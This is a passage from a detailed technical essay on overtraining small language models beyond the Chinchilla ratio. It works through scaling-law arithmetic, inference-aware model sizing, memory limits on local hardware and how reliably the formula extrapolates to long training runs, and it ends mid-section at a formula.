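# Overtraining small AI models and how fast frontier capability reaches local hardware

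## What overtraining means and what the lag measures

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. The best models run in data centres. Smaller ones run on a laptop or a gaming computer's graphics card, and they trail the best by less than their size would suggest. People who plan around these systems need to know when a model as good as today's best will run on a personal computer. Part of the answer may be that many companies train their small models on far more text than the cheapest route to the same quality would require, which is called overtraining. Working out whether overtraining brings that date forward, and how much of the short delay before small models match the best has other causes, takes a little arithmetic and a careful definition of the delay.

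### The quantities involved

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Model size is usually measured by parameter count, so an "8B" model has eight billion parameters. Models process and generate text as *tokens*, fragments that are often shorter than a word. The amount of text in a token depends on the software that splits the text, so token counts from different models are not quite comparable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models average 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2.

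During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means the right token typically got a probability of about 14 percent.

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. To process one token, a model with N parameters uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which takes about 2N FLOP. Running a trained model in this way is called *inference*. Training adds a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change. This pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the first, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token, and the total *training compute* for D tokens is about 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal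 Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares this estimate with a detailed count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and finds that they never differ by more than about 10 percent.

A *frontier model* is the best-scoring publicly available model at a given date, and it may be accessible only through its owner's servers. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A *local model* is an open-weight model that fits on a stated personal machine and runs there at a usable speed. *Quantization* stores each parameter with fewer bits, which greatly reduces the memory the parameters take up. *Benchmarking quantized LLaMa-based models on the Brazilian Secondary School Exam* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA needs at least 28 GB of graphics memory. At four bits each, its parameters take up only about 3.5 GB.

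### Where twenty tokens per parameter comes from

Until 2022 developers mostly spent their growing budgets on larger models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, asked whether that was the best use of the compute. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss with a formula:

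L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because natural text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit. Increasing N or D reduces its own term more and more slowly, and neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other. With N fixed, no amount of text takes the loss below E + A/N^α.

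Now fix the training compute C. Since C is about 6ND, a model twice as large gets only half as much text. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a function of N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives a condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, adding 1 percent to the parameters would lower the size penalty by as much as the matching 1 percent cut in text would raise the data penalty. If α and β are equal, the best ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/α) whatever the budget. The measured exponents are nearly equal, which is why people can quote a single ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that with both exponents near 0.35, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A. If D = 20N, then C = 120N², so the compute-optimal size for a budget C is the square root of C/120.

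Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. It also takes less compute to run because it is smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split by three methods. The two that looked directly for the best run at each budget gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the constants they published for the formula imply about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 of the original data points off a published chart, fitted them again, and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which bring the ratio back to about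 20. (B is now more than four times A, but the slightly larger β compensates.) These are the better values to use in calculations with the formula.

Missing the optimum raises the loss only slightly at first. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), which also found 20 tokens per parameter close to optimal on a different body of text, includes a curve showing that a model at 100 tokens per parameter ends with a loss only about 1.5 percent above the lowest achievable with the same compute. The optimum also changes with the data and the compute budget. Meta's experiments for Llama 3 pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for the largest model, or about 41 tokens per parameter. The number 20 was measured in 2022 and is now mainly a fixed reference point for describing how far a model departs from it.

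### Why developers went past it

The Chinchilla rule aims for the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, objected that a company serving a model to many users also pays for inference, and that a smaller model trained for longer may cost more to make but will be cheaper in the end. They noted that the rule would give a 10-billion-parameter model 200 billion tokens, whereas their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. That model finished at about 150 tokens per parameter. Their largest, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, stayed at about 21, close to the rule's 20, so they deliberately departed from the rule mostly at the small sizes. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks while running on a single graphics processor. Later that year, *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) described the LLaMA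 models as "over-trained", still putting the term in quotation marks, and followed the same recipe.

Meta went much further with Llama 3, training the 8-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, more than ninety times the Chinchilla ratio. The Llama team wrote that they train their smaller models "for much longer than is compute-optimal" because the resulting models outperform compute-optimal ones at the same inference budget. At release, Meta (2024) put the Chinchilla-optimal amount for this size at roughly 200 billion tokens and reported that performance was still rising at 15 trillion, in proportion to the logarithm of the token count. On such a curve, each doubling of the training text gives about the same gain but requires twice as much additional text as the doubling before.

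Training the 8B Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat more than the 5.9 × 10^23 used for Chinchilla, a model about nine times the size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters. By the formula, that model would have had a lower loss, but it would have needed almost ten times as much compute per token to run. At four bits per parameter, it would also have needed about 39 GB of memory, more than a single gaming card holds. Training the 8B model took little compute by Meta's standards, about 2 percent of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for the largest Llama 3 model.

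The corrected formula gives a compute-optimal amount of about 164 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, with a size penalty of 0.17 and a data penalty of 0.16. Increasing the text to 15 trillion tokens leaves the size penalty unchanged but cuts the data penalty to 0.03, which lowers the loss from about 2.16 to 2.02. Unlimited text could lower it by only another 0.03. These figures extrapolate the formula to thirty times the longest runs it is based on, so they illustrate the mechanism but are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

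The case for overtraining is stronger for a local model than it was for Meta's servers. A company that runs its own servers weighs the expense of training against the expense of running the model, and the best compromise depends on how heavily people will use it. On a laptop, memory limits the model's size, N. Once a model reaches that limit, a developer can raise only the number of training tokens, D. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a very small model, justifies overtraining on the grounds that more training tokens can be a rational choice where inference cost and local deployment are the main constraints, even beyond the number the classical rule prescribes.

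Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended 20. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts the model at about 290 times the recommended ratio, which appears to confuse tokens per parameter with the multiple of the optimum.

### Overtraining is not overfitting

Overtraining differs from overfitting, and the difference matters for whether overtraining can continue. An overfitted model has memorised particulars of its training examples, so its loss on those examples keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. That usually takes many passes over the same material, whereas overtrained language models mostly get new text. In the LLaMA runs, most tokens went through the model once, and only Wikipedia and the books went through about twice. Hoffmann and colleagues had more tokens in their corpus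 than they used, so they could treat the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text.

Overtraining therefore requires a lot of distinct text, and a developer who runs out has to repeat it, which makes overfitting a real possibility. No term in the formula grows with D, so it doesn't predict any harm from long training. Any such harm would have to show up elsewhere, for instance when someone fine-tunes the finished model for a new task.

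### Three lags

The *lag* is the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and a model in a stated class matching it. The lag depends heavily on the class, but people who quote "the lag" often don't name one.

The shortest lag is the time open-weight models of any size take to match the frontier. Epoch AI, the research group where Besiroglu and colleagues did their replication, estimated that it averaged four months for early 2026. This lag depends mainly on how quickly the companies that publish their parameters catch up with those that do not. It is of little use to someone running models at home, because the strongest open-weight models are too big for home machines. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, has 235 billion parameters, which would take up nearly 120 GB at four bits each.

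The lag is longer for a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at 6 to 12 months for a machine with one top card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI added that the true lag may be somewhat longer because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

The lag is longer still for an ordinary laptop, because without a strong graphics card it has enough memory and speed only for models of a few billion parameters. The blogger solresol, who admits to a poor record as a forecaster, describes the same order, with open-weight models first, then local graphics cards, and ordinary office hardware last. For example, a preview version of GPT-4 reached 42 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in November 2023. On Epoch AI's list of models that fit a consumer card, the first to match that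 score was Qwen2.5 32B, ten months later. The first with fewer than ten billion parameters was EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, from the Korean company LG, sixteen months after GPT-4.

Overtraining should matter most for the gaming-card and laptop lags, where memory caps the size of the model. It probably matters less for the lag to any open-weight model, because the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 39 tokens per parameter (15.6 trillion in total), which is close to Meta's own estimate of the optimum. In addition to overtraining the smaller models, Meta used the 405B model to improve them during *post-training*, the further training that follows the main run on text, so a strong 8B model is only weak evidence for the effect of overtraining.

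## Choosing a model's size and training length when it will be used heavily

Touvron and colleagues objected that the Chinchilla rule ignores inference. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, include it by calculating which model reaches a target loss with the least compute for training and inference combined.

### The cheapest model of a given quality

Call the target loss ℓ, and let D_inf be the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime, prompts included. The total compute is

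6ND + 2N·D_inf

and the task is to make it as small as possible while keeping E + A/N^α + B/D^β equal to ℓ. The pairs of N and D that meet this condition form an equal-loss curve. Moving along it towards smaller models raises the size penalty, so D has to grow until the data penalty has fallen by the same amount. The inference term shrinks all the way along. The training term shrinks at first and then climbs steeply, because the text the model needs grows faster than the model shrinks. The cheapest point satisfies

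αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/(3D))

This is the earlier compute-optimal condition with one extra factor. An inference token takes a third as much compute as a training token, so D_inf inference tokens count as D_inf/3 extra training tokens. If nobody uses the model, the factor is 1 and the condition gives the Chinchilla result. Heavy use makes the factor large, so the best model has a larger size penalty and a smaller data penalty, which means fewer parameters and more training text.

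To find D, use this condition to eliminate N from the equal-loss equation:

ℓ − E = (1 + β/α)·B/D^β + (β/α)·(D_inf/3)·B/D^(β+1)

When D_inf is zero, the last term vanishes and one line of algebra gives D. Otherwise, D appears under two different fractional powers and no general formula gives the solution, so Sardana and colleagues use Newton's method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it using the slope of the curve.

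The gains depend on how heavily people use the model. For the quality of a compute-optimal 7B model and 10^11 inference tokens, the cheapest choice is a 6B model on 1.18 times the text, which saves less than 1 percent. For the quality of a 30B model and 10^13 inference tokens, it is a 13.6B model on 2.84 times the text. Training compute rises from about 2.8 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, inference compute falls from 6.0 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^23, and the total drops by 28 percent. (The 30B baseline is optimal by the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published, so it already has 52 tokens per parameter, not 20.)

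Counting only FLOP understates the benefit of training a smaller model for longer, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends most of its time waiting for memory. Sardana and colleagues also estimate costs in dollars, assuming that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed in training and in reading prompts but only 1 percent in generating output. At the 30B quality level, with about 5 trillion inference tokens, the model that minimizes FLOP has 16.4B parameters and trains on 3.27 trillion tokens, using 16 percent fewer FLOP than the baseline. The model that minimizes dollars has 8.58B parameters and trains on 12.1 trillion tokens, which cuts the cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. That is about 1,400 training tokens per parameter, not far from the 1,875 of Llama 3 8B.

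### Matching a 70B model with an 8B one

By the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28), an 8B model would need about 26 trillion training tokens to match the loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, so its loss is 1.937. An 8B model has a size penalty of 0.175, which leaves 0.072 for the data penalty. The number of tokens required is therefore (410.7/0.072)^(1/0.28), or about 26 trillion.

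Training the 8B model therefore takes 1.24 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2.1 times the 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, but each inference token takes 8.75 times less compute. For two models of equal quality, Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the general break-even point as the extra training compute divided by the compute saved per inference token. Here, 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP divided by 1.24 × 10^11 gives about 5.3 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, a service would reach 5.3 trillion tokens in less than two months.

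Beating the 70B model doesn't make the 8B model the best choice, though. The same formula gives these points on the equal-loss curve, with compute in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute | Total with 10 trillion inference tokens | Total with 150 trillion inference tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1.4 trillion | 0.59 | 1.99 | 21.6 |
| 30B | 2.7 trillion | 0.49 | 1.09 | 9.5 |
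| 16B | 6.0 trillion | 0.57 | 0.89 | 5.4 |
| 8B | 26 trillion | 1.24 | 1.40 | 3.6 |
| 5B | 180 trillion | 5.41 | 5.51 | 6.9 |

At 10 trillion inference tokens, the cheapest model has about 16 billion parameters. 8B becomes the best size only when demand reaches about 150 trillion tokens. The table also shows that 70B was never the cheapest size to train to this loss, at least with these constants.

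Below 8B parameters, the amount of training text needed to reach a loss of 1.937 rises steeply. By the formula, a 4B model would need about 1,000 trillion tokens, and a model with fewer than 2.9 billion parameters could not reach that loss with any amount of text, because the size penalty must be below 0.247.

These figures are sensitive to small changes in the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded their exponents. Sardana and colleagues use the less rounded values 0.336 and 0.283, which raise the 8B model's requirement from 26 to 63 trillion tokens and the break-even point to about 20 trillion. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the smallest possible size is nearly 11 billion parameters, so an 8B model could never match Chinchilla's loss on the same kind of text. The trade-off has the same shape under different constants, but the exact size at which it stops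 working changes.

### When demand is uncertain

The company has to choose N and D before it knows how many people will use the model. Zhao and Ren show that if compute per token is fixed, expected demand is enough to calculate the average saving, but the chance of saving anything depends on the whole distribution of possible demand. Suppose a developer sees a one-in-ten chance of 100 trillion inference tokens and otherwise expects almost none. Average demand is then about 10 trillion, well above the break-even point of 5.3 trillion. The 8B model therefore saves compute on average, but there is a nine-in-ten chance that it uses more compute than it saves. Sardana and colleagues assume that two models of equal quality attract equal use, but note that a smaller one may attract more because it responds faster.

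Epoch AI's rule, which needs less detail, is to use roughly equal compute for training and inference. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and could cut inference tenfold by using ten times as much for training. The total would fall from 101 to 20. Repeating such trades, in either direction, lowers the total until the two are roughly equal. If β orders of magnitude of extra training compute reduce inference compute by α orders of magnitude, the best share for training is α/(α + β), which stays fairly close to one half unless α and β differ greatly. The rows in the table with the lowest totals fit this reasonably well, with training taking 64 percent of the total at 16B and 34 percent at 8B. The rule fails beyond the range where training and inference compute can be traded for each other. Epoch AI estimates that overtraining alone extends this range to about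 16 times more training compute for 5 times less inference compute.

### Two reasons to overtrain

The calculation so far applies to a company that pays for inference. The maker of a local model doesn't pay for inference and is limited instead by the memory ceiling, here called N_max, though people often use the same calculation to explain small open-weight models. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) formulates the memory-limited problem directly as finding the lowest loss for a fixed training compute among models with at most a given number of parameters.

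For an ordinary model the solution is short. If the compute-optimal size for the budget C is below the ceiling, the ceiling has no effect. It starts to bind when C exceeds about 120·N_max², which for 8 billion parameters is 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Beyond that, the best model sits at the ceiling and the rest of the budget goes into text:

D = C/(6·N_max)

Tokens per parameter are then C/(6·N_max²). Doubling the budget doubles the ratio, and doubling the ceiling cuts it to a quarter.

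Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, describes one such decision in *The Smol Training Playbook*. For its SmolLM3 model, the team first chose 3 billion parameters, which was large enough for reasoning and tool use but small enough to run quickly on local machines. It then secured 384 of Nvidia's H100 processors for roughly a month, which set the training length at 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. The compute, around 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been enough to train a compute-optimal model of about 41 billion parameters. The team did not use a demand forecast to choose the training length. Hugging Face does give heavy use after an open release as a general reason to overtrain, though other people pay for most of that use.

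A company serving its own model can be expected to overtrain more as traffic grows, and hardly at all when it expects little. It would stop when another trillion training tokens would cost more than they save. The maker of a local model can be expected to overtrain more as its training budget grows, however many people download the model, and less as home machines gain memory. The formula gives no stopping point in this case, but in practice the maker stops when the money would do more good elsewhere or the training text runs out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions one alternative, distilling a large model into a small one.

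Both motives can apply at once. Meta used Llama 3 in its own products and also released the parameters, so it isn't possible to tell from the 8B model's training length which motive determined it. The difference matters for a forecast because traffic, training budgets and laptop memory will not grow at the same speed.

A shortage of new text is another reason to train small models for a long time. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds an overfitting term to the loss formula. The term grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of distinct text. With a fixed pool of text, the best model size therefore levels off as compute increases, and eventually falls. However, more and more of the tokens in D = C/(6·N_max) will be repeats, which help less than new text.

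### Speed and memory depend on more than size

The basic calculation assumes that the cost of running a model depends only on N. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) found that models of the same size can differ by up to 3.5 times in *latency*, the time they take to respond. A model processes text in a series of layers. The chip has to finish one layer before starting the next, but it can do much of the work inside a layer in parallel, so a wide model with few layers runs faster than a narrow one of the same size with many.

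They also object that nobody can measure lifetime demand in advance, which makes the Sardana method hard to apply. Their version minimises loss subject to limits on parameters, training tokens and latency. They account for the model's shape by multiplying the Chinchilla formula by (1 + εR^γ), where R is layer width divided by the number of layers, and they fit ε and γ on small training runs. Their Morph-1B, with 12 wide layers, took 1.96 seconds on a test where a 24-layer model of the same size took 3.61. Both models had trained on the same 30 billion tokens and scored the same on average.

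In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach for looking at shape alone, since removing layers tends to hurt a model after fine-tuning. They keep the number of layers fixed and vary the width and how parameters are divided between attention, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, and the blocks that process each token separately. They trained more than 200 models, all at 100 tokens per parameter, and used the fitted law to redesign Meta's Llama 3.2 models at 1 and 3 billion parameters. The redesigned models generated up to 42 percent more text per second and scored slightly better. The 2.1-point accuracy gain that the abstract reports alongside this speed-up came from a different 1B design, tuned for low loss. All these tests ran on data-centre processors, and the law doesn't cover models above 3 billion parameters or post-training.

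Another option is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only one or a few of them. Compute depends on the parameters a token uses, called the *active parameters*, but memory has to hold all the parameters. Ludziejewski and colleagues found, after more than 280 training runs, that these models can help even when memory is limited, as on a laptop. At the same total size (1.1 billion parameters) and training compute, models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than an overtrained ordinary model, because having fewer active parameters let them train on more text. When running, the two-expert model also used 36 percent less compute per token, and the four-expert model 61 percent less.

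The advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as the training budget grows relative to memory. For a 24 GB gaming card, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that 16 experts are best at 10^21 FLOP and 4 at 10^22, but an ordinary model is best from 10^23 upwards. With that much compute, there is little reason to save it by leaving parameters idle. SmolLM3 and Llama 3 8B were both trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. However, the calculation assumes that each parameter is stored in 16 bits. At four bits, the same card holds about four times as many parameters, which puts it closer to their 80 GB case, where 8 experts are best at 10^23 FLOP and an ordinary model at 10^24. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, also supports keeping a larger share of parameters active in small models. Across 446 experiments, the best share fell as the total number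 of parameters grew.

### Reinforcement learning adds another running cost

Developers now spend a large part of their training compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. The model therefore runs heavily before it has any users. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that ordinary training on text teaches the model something at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may need thousands or even millions of generated tokens before feedback arrives. Each generated token takes compute in proportion to the model's active parameters, so a smaller model trained on more text uses less compute during reinforcement learning as well as afterwards. Having a finished model try each question many times, the case in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining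 Compute-Optimal*, also favors a smaller model trained on more text.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, gave a rough estimate of how to divide compute between training a model and serving it. He starts from the heuristic that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is usually lowest where the two are about equal. He applies it to the compute used in three stages: 6 FLOP per parameter per token for the main training run, 2 to 6 for reinforcement learning, depending on how many of the generated attempts developers train on, and 2 for serving users. The parameter count appears in all three and cancels. After allowing for chips running less efficiently when they generate text, he concludes that each stage should handle roughly the same number of tokens.

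Pope then guesses that a leading model serves about 50 million tokens a second for two months, or around 200 trillion tokens in total. Patel had heard, without a firm source, that one such model was trained on 150 trillion tokens. If a model has perhaps 100 billion active parameters, the Chinchilla rule would call for 2 trillion training tokens, so Pope estimates that these models are overtrained about a hundredfold.

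The weak point of the hundredfold estimate is the model's size, N. Splitting compute equally ties the number of training tokens to the amount of use but doesn't determine N, so the estimate depends on a guess of 100 billion active parameters. If the true number were 400 billion, the estimate would fall to about 25-fold. The equal split matters less. Patel suggested giving half the compute to serving and a quarter to each kind of training, and Pope agreed that this was just as valid and changed little.

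The maker of a local model does pay to run it during reinforcement learning, which happens in the maker's own data centre. Because the memory ceiling has already fixed the model's size, compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_RL, reduces the compute left for training on text, and the training length becomes D = (C − C_RL)/(6·N_max). A maker that spends half its budget on reinforcement learning trains on half as many tokens per parameter as the simple formula gives, so a falling ratio of tokens to parameters in new small models could mean that their makers have moved compute into post-training.

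## How far the scaling formula can be trusted for long training runs

These calculations use the Chinchilla formula far outside the range of the runs it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it mostly to models with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3 8B had 1,875 and SmolLM3 about 3,700. In a short run, the penalties for limited model size and limited data are both large, and the formula can fit well as long as their sum is right. In a long run, the data penalty has almost gone, so the loss depends mainly on E + A/N^α, the floor for a model of that size, and short runs stay well above that floor. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03 in their corrected fit, which is as large as the entire data penalty that the same fit predicts for an 8B model after 15 trillion tokens. Errors in E, A and α partly cancel, but they may not cancel at a hundred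 times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

The compute-optimal ratio is more reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* compared the parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for 50 models with the counts from a standard formula. All 50 differed, by an average of 7.4 percent, but fits to either set of counts gave a best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

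### Training at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to study long training runs. The models came in six sizes, from 151 million to 6 billion parameters, and were trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Each run made a single pass over web pages and code, without repeating any text. Even in the longest run, which trained the 151M model on 1.5 trillion tokens, the loss kept falling and the average score on a set of benchmark tasks kept rising.

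However, only 13 of this experiment's 47 runs went above 100 tokens per parameter, and only the 151M model went above 1,000. The 6B model was trained once, at 20 tokens per parameter.

The gains didn't plateau, but they may have been smaller than the formula predicts. Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula four times, first to the runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then to progressively longer ones. The table gives their constants, with the published Chinchilla constants for comparison. The last two columns use each set of constants to predict how much an 8B model's loss falls when its training text grows from 160 billion tokens (20 per parameter) to 15 trillion, and how much text it would need to match a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

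| Runs in the fit | α | β | A | B | E | Fall in loss | Tokens to match 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 7.199 | 25.97 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 16 trillion |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 14.23 | 39.54 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 34 trillion |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 17.07 | 35.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 158 trillion |
| All 47 runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 33.66 | 138.9 | 1.45 | 0.19 | impossible |
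| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 1.69 | 0.22 | 26 trillion |

Each time longer runs are added to the fit, the predicted benefit of extra text shrinks. Sardana and colleagues conclude that a formula fitted at ordinary ratios overestimates what long training achieves. This is clearly true of the fit to their own short runs, which predicts about twice the gain that the fit to all their runs does. It is less clear for the Chinchilla data. The published Chinchilla constants give a fall of 0.22, close to the 0.19 from the full refit, but the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give only 0.13. The Chinchilla runs used different text and somewhat different models from those of Sardana and colleagues, which may explain the gap between 0.13 and 0.19 as much as the length of the runs does.

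Sardana and colleagues also report that none of their four curves fits the long runs of the 151M model well. They suspect that the formula isn't flexible enough to describe both very small and larger models.

### The 8B model again

With the published constants, an 8B model could match the 70B one by training on 26 trillion tokens. With the constants refit to all 47 runs, it couldn't match the 70B model on any amount of text. The refit gives the 70B model a size penalty of 0.376 and a data penalty of 0.169, which together with E make a loss of 1.995. The 8B model's size penalty alone is 0.555, so its loss can't go below 2.005. A model would need at least about 8.9 billion parameters to match the 70B one.

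An 8B model misses by only 0.01, which is within the rounding of the constants. The paper gives α to two decimal places, and raising it from 0.175 to 0.185 lowers the minimum size from 10.4 billion to 7.6 billion parameters. The change from "158 trillion tokens" to "impossible" also depends on just four runs, all with models of 367 million parameters or fewer.

A stronger reason to doubt the refit at this scale is that its constants put the compute-optimal training length for a 70B model at about 170 billion tokens, or 2.4 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found about 20 per parameter, and runs below 20 in the Sardana experiment used compute less efficiently. Because the refit gets the 70B optimum so wrong, it is a poor guide to how much training an 8B model needs to match a 70B model. The largest model in the fit had 6 billion parameters, so the 70B figure extrapolates to a model more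 than ten times larger.

The refit undermines the claim that an 8B model could match the 70B one with 26 trillion tokens, though it does not establish that 8.9 billion parameters is a real limit. Reasonable fits put the requirement anywhere from 16 trillion tokens to infinity, and the corrected Chinchilla constants, which come from other data, also imply that a match is impossible.

### Is there a smallest workable size?

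The formula implies a minimum size in general. With unlimited text, a small model matches a compute-optimal one only if its size penalty is no larger than the other model's two penalties together. At the optimum the data penalty is α/β times the size penalty, so the smallest possible model, as a fraction of the compute-optimal size, is

(1 + α/β)^(−1/α)

This is about 10 percent with the published constants and 15 percent with the corrected ones. It is 4.5 percent with the refit to all 47 runs.

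The best-known claim puts the minimum size higher. In *Go smol or go home*, a 2023 blog post, de Vries set the "critical model size" at around 30 percent of the compute-optimal size because the extra training compute reaches about 100 percent in that region. Halving the compute-optimal size raises compute by only 20 percent, but cutting it to a quarter raises compute by 188 percent. De Vries warned that 30 percent shouldn't be treated as a hard threshold and that nobody had fitted the formula to small models trained for a long time.

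The blog Educating Silicon redid the calculation with the corrected constants, which make the curve steeper. To match the loss of a compute-optimal model, a model 30 percent of its size needs 2.7 times the compute, one at 20 percent needs 15 times, and one at 17.5 percent needs 66 times. The blog places Llama 3 8B at about 20 percent, but it mistakenly compares tokens per parameter with a column of total tokens. Llama 3 8B is at about 24 percent on the same curve, where a model needs five to six times the compute.

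Sardana and colleagues replied that their losses never levelled off, so they found no evidence for a critical size. I doubt that this answers de Vries. A small model's loss can keep falling throughout training but approach a floor that is still above the loss of a model ten times its size. The refit by Sardana and colleagues has such a floor. Refuting de Vries's claim would require training a small model until it matched a compute-optimal model several times larger than the supposed limit allows.

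For a developer the dispute matters less than it seems, because the compute bill becomes prohibitive well before the minimum size.

### Predicting long runs from short ones

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested extrapolation directly. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They assumed that α and β are equal, which allows the formula to be rewritten in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

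L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))·C^(−η)

Here η is half of α, and a and b are rescaled versions of A and B. If this is right, plotting the reducible loss (L − E) against compute on logarithmic axes gives parallel straight lines, one for each ratio of tokens to parameters. Gadre and colleagues found nearly parallel lines for ratios from 20 to 640, but models trained at a ratio of 5 did not follow the trend.

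They then fitted the constants to five small runs. Four trained models of 11 to 411 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth trained the 11M model on 320 tokens per parameter. The fitted formula predicted the loss of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 0.7 percent. That run took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones combined.

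This is the best evidence that the formula extrapolates at all, but a 0.7 percent error in loss can mean a twofold error in training tokens because loss curves are very flat in this region. Under the refit to all 47 Sardana runs, an 8B model has a loss of about 2.10 after 15 trillion tokens, and lowering it by 0.7 percent would take about twice as many tokens.

Benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss. For a 6.9B model trained on one of the collections, Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within 0.05 percent. Their predictions for four individual tasks were off by 5 to 26 percent, and by as much as 82 percent with the other two collections. The accurate prediction of the average also depended on including a 1.4B model in the fit. Without it, that prediction was off by 10.6 percent.

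Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, offer an explanation for why the formula drifts at the extremes. Because the Chinchilla formula adds two separate penalties, a given amount of extra text lowers the loss equally at every model size. In a grid of 404 training runs, Videau and colleagues found instead that extra text mostly helps larger models more. That is bad news for overtraining, which relies on small models making good use of it. Their alternative adds one exponent, k, to tie the two penalties together:

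L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

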